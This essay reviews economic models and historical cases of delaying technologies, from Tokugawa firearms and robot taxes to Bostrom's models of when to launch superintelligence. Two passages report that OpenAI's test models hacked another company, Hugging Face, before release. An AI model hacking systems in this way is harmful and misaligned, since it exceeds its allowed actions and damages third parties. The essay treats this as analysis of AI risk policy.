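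The data cannot show whether lobbying can keep a technology out permanently, because all twenty technologies spread. The 2005 version of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* models an old industry that can sometimes exclude its rival permanently, because firms that regulation keeps out of the market never earn enough to lobby back. The 2006 version assumes this cannot happen, on the ground that political barriers have not stopped technologies permanently in practice.

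### Collections of restrained technologies

Finding suppressed technologies requires searching for them directly, as Maas has done. His essay for Verfassungsblog describes some odd delays. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, although nobody seems to have opposed it before then.

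Other examples bear more directly on competition. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early computer network that Maas compares to the internet. These decisions are striking because the governments faced dangerous rivals. But some of the states that gave up nuclear weapons could rely on an ally's, and cancelling OGAS did not stop the Americans from building their own networks.

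Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because they remember dangerous new weapons and the arms treaties that failed to stop them, but rarely hear about weapons that were never built. Plans for those weapons may not even have been recorded. Anyone who judges from well-known technologies will therefore think technology is harder to stop than it is. He concludes that his own survey may undercount cases of restraint.

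The argument about memory is convincing, but it does not show how many cases are missing. A list of cases of restraint can also include projects that would have failed anyway. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, and he gives cost as one reason they were abandoned. Until someone checks the listed cases, the total is weak evidence of how often governments gave up something that would have worked.

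Maas is also cautious about applying this history to AI. The technologies that countries gave up unilaterally often needed long development, with an uncertain result and no profitable product along the way. Often a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. By contrast, several AI companies compete, and they sell products at every stage of development.

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Besides nuclear power, it has investigated solar geoengineering and human challenge trials. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates, including CFCs, GM crops and the genetic engineering of humans. Its work overlaps with the seven cases here, and only geoengineering and challenge trials add much.

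Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits a thousand times as large by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe. This reasoning is circular, because showing that the method is safe would require experiments.

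For years most climate scientists avoided the subject. In 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. One respected person could evidently undo much of a restraint that rested on professional disapproval. Restraint on using the method has been easier to maintain so far, because a government loses little by waiting while the damage from warming is still fairly low and the method would work within months or a few years.

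Between 1970 and 2018, researchers ran at least 60 human challenge trials, in which they deliberately infect volunteers. Ethics boards, which must approve medical experiments, have good reason to refuse, because they take the blame if a volunteer dies and get little credit if a vaccine arrives early. In its list, AI Impacts estimates that not using these trials for covid led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, though its essay on the project gives much vaguer figures.

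Scientific disapproval may explain why geoengineering and cloning went unused in so many countries even without a treaty. Public attitudes vary more between countries than scientific opinion does, as the contrast between French and Italian nuclear policy suggests. Scientific disapproval works best while a technology is young and few people can work on it, whereas many researchers have already built careers on AI.

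For nuclear power and the other two cases, AI Impacts is most unsure how much of the benefit any particular firm or government could have kept. Across the three, it cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of their products' value, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

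The most famous example of a country giving up a useful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor, described how the Japanese took up firearms in the sixteenth century, became highly skilled at making and using them, and then went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised his claim as a rejection of guns that began in 1637 and lasted more than 200 years, and called it history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock.

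Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that historians of Japan have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s for lack of evidence in the archives. The decree of 1588, which supposedly disarmed villagers, was mainly about who could carry swords, which marked a person's class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while warriors owned 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836.

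The Tokugawa rulers controlled who could make and own firearms, but firearms stayed in everyday use. Military demand also fell, and gunsmiths received fewer orders as the decades passed. Maas's list still describes this as a 250-year ban, which is another reason to check the candidate cases before counting them.

Perrin also drew the wider lesson that a country can live well without economic growth. The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how the episode proved this.

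The episode does fit the competition argument. After putting down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no serious war for two centuries. Its rulers had cut most foreign contact in the 1630s, and no neighbour attacked. Japanese armies could therefore keep their matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, without losing anything to a rival with better ones. In 1853 Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open its ports, and within a few years Japanese lords were buying modern rifles from abroad.

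## When delay is worthwhile: learning about harms and protecting workers

Americans have held back nuclear power for about fifty years, and pollution from the coal they burned instead has killed many people. A restraint can therefore last despite competition and still be a mistake. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how people use the extra time, for example to find out whether a technology is dangerous or to let workers move to other jobs.

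### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology brings a country a gain of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is harmful. It has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. If the country waits a few years, any gain or loss counts for a tenth less because it comes later.

| | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
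| **Adopt now** | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| **Wait and learn the truth** | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| **Wait, learn nothing, then adopt** | 90 | −270 | 18 |
| **Wait and learn, but a rival adopts now** | 90 | −300 | 12 |

Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, which would gain a country 100, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful, which would lose it 300. Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so it is a reasonable bet. But suppose waiting would reveal whether the technology is harmful and reduce the gain from 100 to 90. The country could then wait and adopt only if the technology proved harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting gives up at most 10 and avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 300.

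All of this gain comes from learning. A country that waits and learns nothing faces the same gamble a few years later, so a moratorium without research is slightly worse than no moratorium. But even research with only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a harmful technology makes waiting worth about 23, which still beats adopting now. Waiting is less attractive when the possible harm is smaller. If the harm were 50 instead of 300, adopting now would be worth 70, and waiting until research showed whether the technology was harmful would be worth only slightly more.

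Waiting is worthwhile partly because nobody can withdraw the technology once it is adopted. If the country could adopt now, notice any harm and stop after losing only 30, adopting now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

The last row assumes that a rival adopts immediately and that the harm reaches everyone, as the harm from CFCs does. A country that waits then suffers the 300 anyway and only reduces its own benefit, so it would do better to adopt, since 20 is more than 12. In this example, though, waiting is better unless the rival's probability of adopting is above about 87 per cent. That threshold would be lower if the rival also took customers from the country that waited. If the harm stays within the country that adopts, a rival's early adoption helps other countries, because they can watch what happens.

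### Gradual adoption when a disaster is possible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to technologies that most of the economy could use, such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody knows about yet, which a "disaster" would reveal at an unpredictable date. Sectors using it would then suffer damage greater than its benefits, and some could not switch back to the old technology. The damage is proportional to the new technology's capability, because a better tool for producing disinformation, for example, does more harm.

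People become more confident as time passes without a disaster. If they start with a probability μ₀ that a disaster will come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then after t quiet years

probability = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

A sector should switch once its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones last.

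In their numerical example, people start with a 20 per cent probability of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the best path as long as no disaster occurs:

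| Years | Probability of a disaster | Sectors using the technology (2.6% growth) | Sectors using the technology (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. After the first few decades, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its possible damage also grows faster and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state that this result requires the damage to be large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

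The sixty-year path also depends on the assumption that damage continues forever in sectors that cannot switch back. The model discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year totals 500 times its first-year amount, while damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year totals only about 71 times that amount. If people eventually learned to repair the damage, both totals would be much smaller and faster adoption would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their model's parameter values are hugely uncertain, so their argument for starting with the safest uses is more convincing than any specific timeline for adoption.

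Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology would slow them down, but a uniform tax can fail because it does not change which sectors adopt first. Suppose misuse would do damage of 5 in social media, of which the companies would bear only 1, and damage of 2 in farming, all of which farmers would bear. Social media companies would then adopt first, although society would be better off if farmers did. A uniform tax high enough to keep the technology out of social media would also keep it off farms.

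A separate tax for each sector would solve this problem, but the government would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with little potential for damage may adopt the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date.

### Harms that people discover only through use

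Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if only real use reveals the harm. (Gans is not the Gan who modelled a joint pause in AI development.)

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two years, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 35 a year. The expected result is 10 − 0.3 × 35 = −0.5 a year, so a country that could not find out whether the technology was harmful would not adopt it. But suppose a year of full use would reveal any harm, waiting would reveal nothing, and the country could withdraw the technology after the first year. It should then adopt at once, because it expects to lose 0.5 in the first year and gain 0.7 × 10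 = 7 in the second.

If the country can't withdraw the technology, full adoption loses 1 over the two years. In Gans's model, adopting at half scale in the first year gives the country a one-in-two chance of noticing any harm that year, and it can expand in the second if it notices none. That plan is worth about 1.1, so even an irreversible technology can be worth trying on a limited scale.

Gans compares how fast a country should adopt a technology at first with how fast it should adopt it if it could learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

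| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn through use** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| **People learn in the lab** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for delay is therefore strongest when laboratory tests are informative and adoption is hard to reverse. Gans points out that testing before sale works well for medicines and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people behave. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

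CFCs show how hard it can be to learn about harms by waiting. Chemists did not suspect the danger until people were already using CFCs around the world, so refrigerator makers who had waited a few years to adopt them would probably have learned nothing about ozone.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) also argues that making firms pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability lets firms use the technology and learn from it, while giving them a reason to avoid uses that might prove harmful. But the main version of his model limits the harm to twice the gain from one step of innovation. Liability would deter a firm much less if the damage could far exceed everything it owned, because it could not pay for it.

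### A cap on how fast use can grow

*Technology Speed Limits* models a firm that repeatedly decides how far to expand a technology it can't scale back later. The firm learns both by expanding and by waiting, and it may know more than the regulator. It also wants to expand more than is best for society, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

The recommended policy caps how far the firm may expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and decides for itself how far to expand. For example, if a new crop could spread in the wild, a regulator might let the seed company plant 100 hectares in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. If the crop began to spread beyond the fields in the second year, the regulator would keep the cap at 1,000.

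The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it may expand to the cap, and society gets the regulator's plan. If the firm knows more, it may stop at 500 hectares because its tests look bad. The firm is less cautious than society, so evidence that makes the firm stop would also make society want to stop. On average, society therefore does at least as well as under the regulator's plan, however the firm learns. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would have no reason to replace later.

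The argument works only if firms hold back for reasons that society shares. AT&T held back the answering machine to protect its own revenue, so a cap on expansion would not have helped the public. The model also does not specify how high the cap should be or who should enforce it. Like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it has no foreign rival that might expand without a cap.

Slower expansion can also give people time to make a technology safer. In the first example, if waiting also gave researchers a 50% chance of fixing a harmful technology, waiting would be worth 72 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 90 = 81. *Technology Speed Limits* shows that the case for a cap still holds when people can reduce the harm over time.

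In June 2026, the paper argued that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its test models had hacked another company. The incident weakens the claim about harm but supports the claim about learning, since OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards afterwards.

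### Slowing automation for workers' sake

A technology that is safe and makes a country richer can still reduce some workers' incomes for many years. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, cite research on Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, the kind most easily automated. By 2007 their wages had fallen by 16 per cent relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

Many of these workers found it hard to move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 per cent left routine jobs each year. At that rate, about half would still be in those jobs after 25 years. In their model, everyone eventually gains from automation, but the affected workers' incomes fall by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and do not recover until 2025. A temporary tax on the machines would have kept these workers' wages higher in the meantime.

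A small tax of this kind costs society little. Suppose a robot that costs 100 a year can replace a worker who earns 105. A 10 per cent tax raises the robot's cost to 110, so the employer keeps the worker. Society loses a saving of 5, and the worker keeps an income of 105. A robot at the same price that replaces work costing 150 is still worth buying, and the government collects 10 in tax.

Slowing invention would do much more economic harm than slowing adoption, because it would make every robot worse or more expensive, including those that save the most. Lehr and Restrepo found no overall benefit from slower technical progress, even without a tax. Costinot and Werning likewise conclude, in an NBER version of their paper on taxing robots and trade, that technological progress is always welcome. These models therefore support delaying adoption but not development.

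The case for a tax also weakens as workers leave the affected jobs. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that the government should tax robots only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working, because younger people can choose other careers. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) instead studies lasting inequality between high-paid and low-paid workers, so its taxes do not end when a generation retires. However, it finds that the best tax may fall as machines improve, even if inequality rises.

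| | What the government taxes | Best tax | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Machines that do routine work | 7.5–10% | 1985 to 1995, then falling |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Chinese imports | 5–10% | 1991 to 2000, then falling |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Robots | 7%, then 3%, then 1% | One decade at each rate, then none |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots | 3.78–6.42% | No fixed end |
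| Costinot and Werning | Chinese imports | 0.02–0.12% | No fixed end |

Guerreiro and colleagues' rates come from their VoxEU column, and Costinot and Werning's come from an April 2022 manuscript. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* gives a lower range for robots, 1 to 3.7 per cent, from the same study by Costinot and Werning. Their tax on imports is much smaller than their tax on robots because each dollar spent on robots affects wages more. Robots and imports have had similar effects on wages, although robots are a much smaller part of the economy.

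All these taxes are modest and would cause only a short delay. If the price of a robot falls by 5 per cent a year, a 10 per cent tax postpones its purchase by about two years. Leicester's hand-spinners kept out spinning machines for much longer, a decade or more. A small tax is also easier than a ban to maintain under foreign competition. If robots account for 5 per cent of a factory's costs, a 10 per cent tax on them raises its total costs by about half a per cent.

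*Slowing down automation may have economic benefits* (Olson, 2022) reports on research by Beraja and Zorzi, who would slow automation much more, cutting its speed in half. According to Lehr and Restrepo's summary, firms automate too much because they weigh present costs against future gains incorrectly. Displaced workers who cannot borrow need money immediately, whereas much of the gain from automation comes later. The argument does not depend on a preference for equality.

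Lehr and Restrepo also apply their model to Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5 per cent within two years from 1990. They find that the government should have lowered tariffs more gradually and still kept a quarter of the original tariffs in 2000. The rapid cut would have made sense if about 20 per cent of the affected workers could change industry each year, but only about 3 per cent did.

### Compensating workers instead

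A common objection to delay is that compensating workers costs less. Suppose a machine saves an employer 30 a year and costs a displaced worker 20. Blocking the machine protects the worker's 20, but the employer forgoes 30. If the government instead allows the machine and transfers 20 from the employer to the worker, the worker loses nothing and the employer is still 10 better off. Lehr and Restrepo agree with Costinot and Werning that if governments could compensate the right people this way, the best tax on technology would be zero.

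Governments find it hard to identify which workers to help. An American programme offers retraining and extra benefits to workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, but officials must first certify that trade was the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of pay that workers lost to trade, the programme's payments rose by less than one cent. General unemployment benefits reach more people but reward some of them for working less. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend combining more generous benefits with a temporary tax on the technology.

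A tax does not fully protect workers either. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that competition from Chinese imports left the affected American workers 9.5 to 12 per cent worse off over their lifetimes, and that even the best tax would have reduced this loss only to somewhat less than 9 per cent. These workers made up 1.6 per cent of the workforce, so the government might have been able to afford direct payments that covered their losses, if officials could have identified the workers.

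Compensation is easier when employers already know who stands to lose, as they did with the West Coast's registered longshoremen in 1960. That year's compensation agreement left out casual workers. A tax on cargo-handling machines might have helped them keep their jobs longer.

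## When delay is worthwhile: catastrophic risk against lives and growth forgone

Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Money can in principle make up for a lost job, but nobody could be compensated after such a catastrophe. Advanced AI might also cure diseases and make people much richer, so delaying it could lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on whether the interests of people who do not exist yet should count.

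### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the view that possible future lives matter as much as present ones. Humanity might eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, as Bostrom supposes, 10²³ people could be alive at a time. If each person lived for about a century, every century of delay would lose 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. The loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers could run simulated human minds, but the argument works without that assumption.

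This looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Bostrom concludes instead that safety matters far more, because humanity might never settle the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it, while extinction loses everything. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

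0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years.

By the same arithmetic, a ten-year moratorium would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

The result depends on giving the distant future almost full weight. If people valued each year 1 per cent less than the year before, a one-year delay would reduce the future's value by about 1 per cent. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify about one year of delay, rather than ten million.

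The delay also has to end, because a moratorium that was never lifted could cause a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. If a ten-year moratorium had a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Counting only people who already exist

Bostrom's argument takes an impersonal view, which counts people who might exist later. Speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, because those people have to live long enough to benefit from the technology.

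Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what a person-affecting view implies for AI. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might help doctors prevent many of those deaths, even those from old age. People alive now can expect to live another 40 years on average. If everyone instead had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they could expect to live about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

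Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 per cent. The startling first figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. A launch that brought wealth but no longer lives would have a threshold of zero, unless the remaining years also became better.

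The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a moratorium want to launch later. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. While they wait, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year, but some people die who could have lived much longer. The wait that gives existing people the highest life expectancy is

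wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then cut it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving the launch and living for centuries. Waiting the extra year would therefore lose about as much as it gained.

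The table shows how long it is best to wait in several other cases, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column gives the best wait if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at first | 50% risk at first | 80% risk at first | 50% risk, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
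| **10%** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If research nearly eliminates the risk within two years, nobody needs to wait longer than that. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes, so launching without delay is better for existing people unless the risk is very high. When progress falls between these extremes, each year of waiting makes the launch noticeably safer but leaves enough risk to justify another year.

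Discounting lengthens most of these waits because it reduces the value of the extra years of life that a successful launch would bring. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

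A higher discount rate instead shortens the best wait if life after the launch is also much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In the case with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

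Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system widely.

This advice assumes that a system does little damage before its release. OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face before their release, so this already looks doubtful. Bostrom also chose the rates of safety progress himself, and nobody knows whether the burst of progress he expects would happen.

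### Who gains and who takes the risk

An average life expectancy hides large differences between people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. Under his formula, in the 50 per cent case, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years.

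Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues this would usually favour an earlier launch, since old and sick people would count for more. It would favour a later launch if people who reach about seventy have already had a full life and gain little from further years. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because a study of hospital patients over 80 found that most would give up very little of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

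The models also assume that a successful launch extends everyone's life. Suppose only one person in a hundred could get the treatment. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years. Launching at once would still raise the average if the risk of catastrophe were below about 25 per cent, but 99 per cent of people would take that risk without gaining any extra years.

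In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

The consent objection is strong against a company or government that decides alone. But it does not determine how long to wait, because delay also harms people who never agreed to it. For example, a dying patient who would gladly accept the risk loses the chance to do so. A vote would be a fairer way to decide, but it would still impose the result on the losing side, some of whom could die because of it.

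Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people often answer strange questions differently after thinking about them. Still, Bostrom himself points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he allows for this reluctance, the best delays become somewhat longer, though rarely by decades.

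### What changes if humanity's survival counts

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom himself did so much to establish. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström finds this evasive because the paper could still encourage people who want to race ahead.

Bostrom's simple model treats a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of half the population. Most people would probably think the first is worse, because it might leave nobody to carry on. If a person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, the best wait in the earlier example rises from 9.4 years to about 17, assuming that waiting itself does not endanger humanity.

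A fully impersonal view can favour an even longer wait. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) in which superintelligence could remove a background risk of extinction, for example from engineered diseases. Binder's rule is to wait as long as a year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a proportion greater than the yearly background risk.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. Under Binder's rule, the wait is about 38 years, and launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. In the person-affecting model, launch was acceptable at a risk of 19 per cent. The results differ because about 2.5 per cent of existing people die each year, while humanity as a whole faces a much smaller danger. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, Binder's rule would also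 give a wait of about 17 years.

Both views favour waiting in this example, but they disagree about how long. They disagree most when safety research is slow. If research cut a 50 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's undiscounted model would favour launching at once, whereas Binder's rule would favour waiting more than 150 years if the background risk stayed at 0.1 per cent.

### Economic growth against extinction

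Jones (2024), in a model that Bostrom summarises, considers how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If the AI makes people richer without making them live longer, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

For example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income has a value of 6, and that the first 10 per cent rise in consumption adds 0.1 to the value of every later year. Extinction would eliminate the whole value of those years, so a 1 per cent risk reduces their expected value by about 0.06 each. This is less than the 0.1 gain, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile.

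If each further 10 per cent rise also adds 0.1, the society should continue until a year of life is worth 10, because the expected loss from a year's risk then equals the gain from a year's growth. That would take 40 years, during which consumption would rise about 45-fold. There would be a 33 per cent chance that everyone had died by then.

Suppose instead that the value of a 10 per cent rise halves whenever consumption doubles. A year of life could then never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. The society should stop in the fifth year, after taking a total risk of less than 5 per cent. The growth and the danger are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how much people who are already rich gain by becoming richer.

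Jones also finds that people should tolerate a much greater total risk if AI reduces deaths. Someone who already has plenty of money may gain little from doubling it but a great deal from living twice as long. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical gains than on added wealth.

Growing wealth may still lead people to spend more on safety, because extra consumption becomes less valuable relative to extra years of life as a society gets richer. Aschenbrenner (2020) applies this idea to threats to humanity. According to Bostrom's summary, he suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's chances of survival, even if it made each year more dangerous.

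For example, suppose the period ends once incomes have quadrupled. At 2 per cent growth that takes 70 years, and a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 per cent adds up to about 13 per cent. At 4 per cent growth it takes about 35 years. Even if the yearly risk rose to 0.3 per cent, the total would be only about 10 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's argument fails if doubling the rate of growth at least doubles the yearly danger, because the same total risk, or more, then falls within fewer years. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI, which could both cause the faster growth and be the main source of danger. The argument is more convincing for growth from safer technologies.

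### Pauses that make matters worse

A delay that looks worthwhile in a model can do harm if governments carry it out badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and leave people less willing to pause when pausing would help. It might exempt military projects, which would move AI work into secret programmes with less oversight. Enforcement might also require a surveillance system that outlasts the danger.

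Another problem is a build-up of unused computing power, often called a compute overhang. Suppose a three-year pause bans the training of larger models while the supply of chips doubles every year. Developers could then train the first model after the pause on eight times as many chips as the last one before it. If better methods also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the eightfold increase in chips would be equivalent to an increase of about 216 times with the old methods. Without a pause, developers would have built several models of intermediate size, and people could have learned from the problems of each.

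The size of the jump depends on how the pause works. A ban on larger models would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers might build fewer, although companies would still need chips to run existing models. A government could also raise the permitted size of models in steps after the pause, much like the cap on expansion in *Technology Speed Limits*. An overhang is therefore a stronger reason to plan the end of a pause carefully than to reject every pause.

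Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and a worldwide ban longer still, though both would be harder to end. For instance, if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each generation might prefer to postpone the launch again.

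Bostrom's models also assume that someone can enforce the waits. In Gan's main example, two rival countries stop gaining from a joint pause after about 19 months, far short of the nine years in the 50 per cent case. A short pause could still reduce the risk, but only if it came while safety research was progressing rapidly.

### Speeding up protection instead of slowing everything

A uniform delay holds back protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Differential technological development would instead put the protective ones first.

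Bostrom's formula shows how much extra funding could help. In the 50 per cent case, if it made the risk fall by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the best wait would shorten from 9.4 years to 7.3, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 10. Existing people would get the benefits sooner and more safely, and future generations would also face less danger.

Better medicine would also help, because fewer people would die during the wait. If it halved the current death rate, the best wait would rise to about 15 years and the risk at launch would fall to about 10 per cent. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which age-related decline drops by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

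Governments can fund protective research without asking their rivals to hold back, so this part of the strategy is easier than a moratorium. They would still face the competition argument when they tried to restrain risky work, and they would have to distinguish that work from protective research. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can reduce the danger, but it also makes the system more useful and easier to sell.

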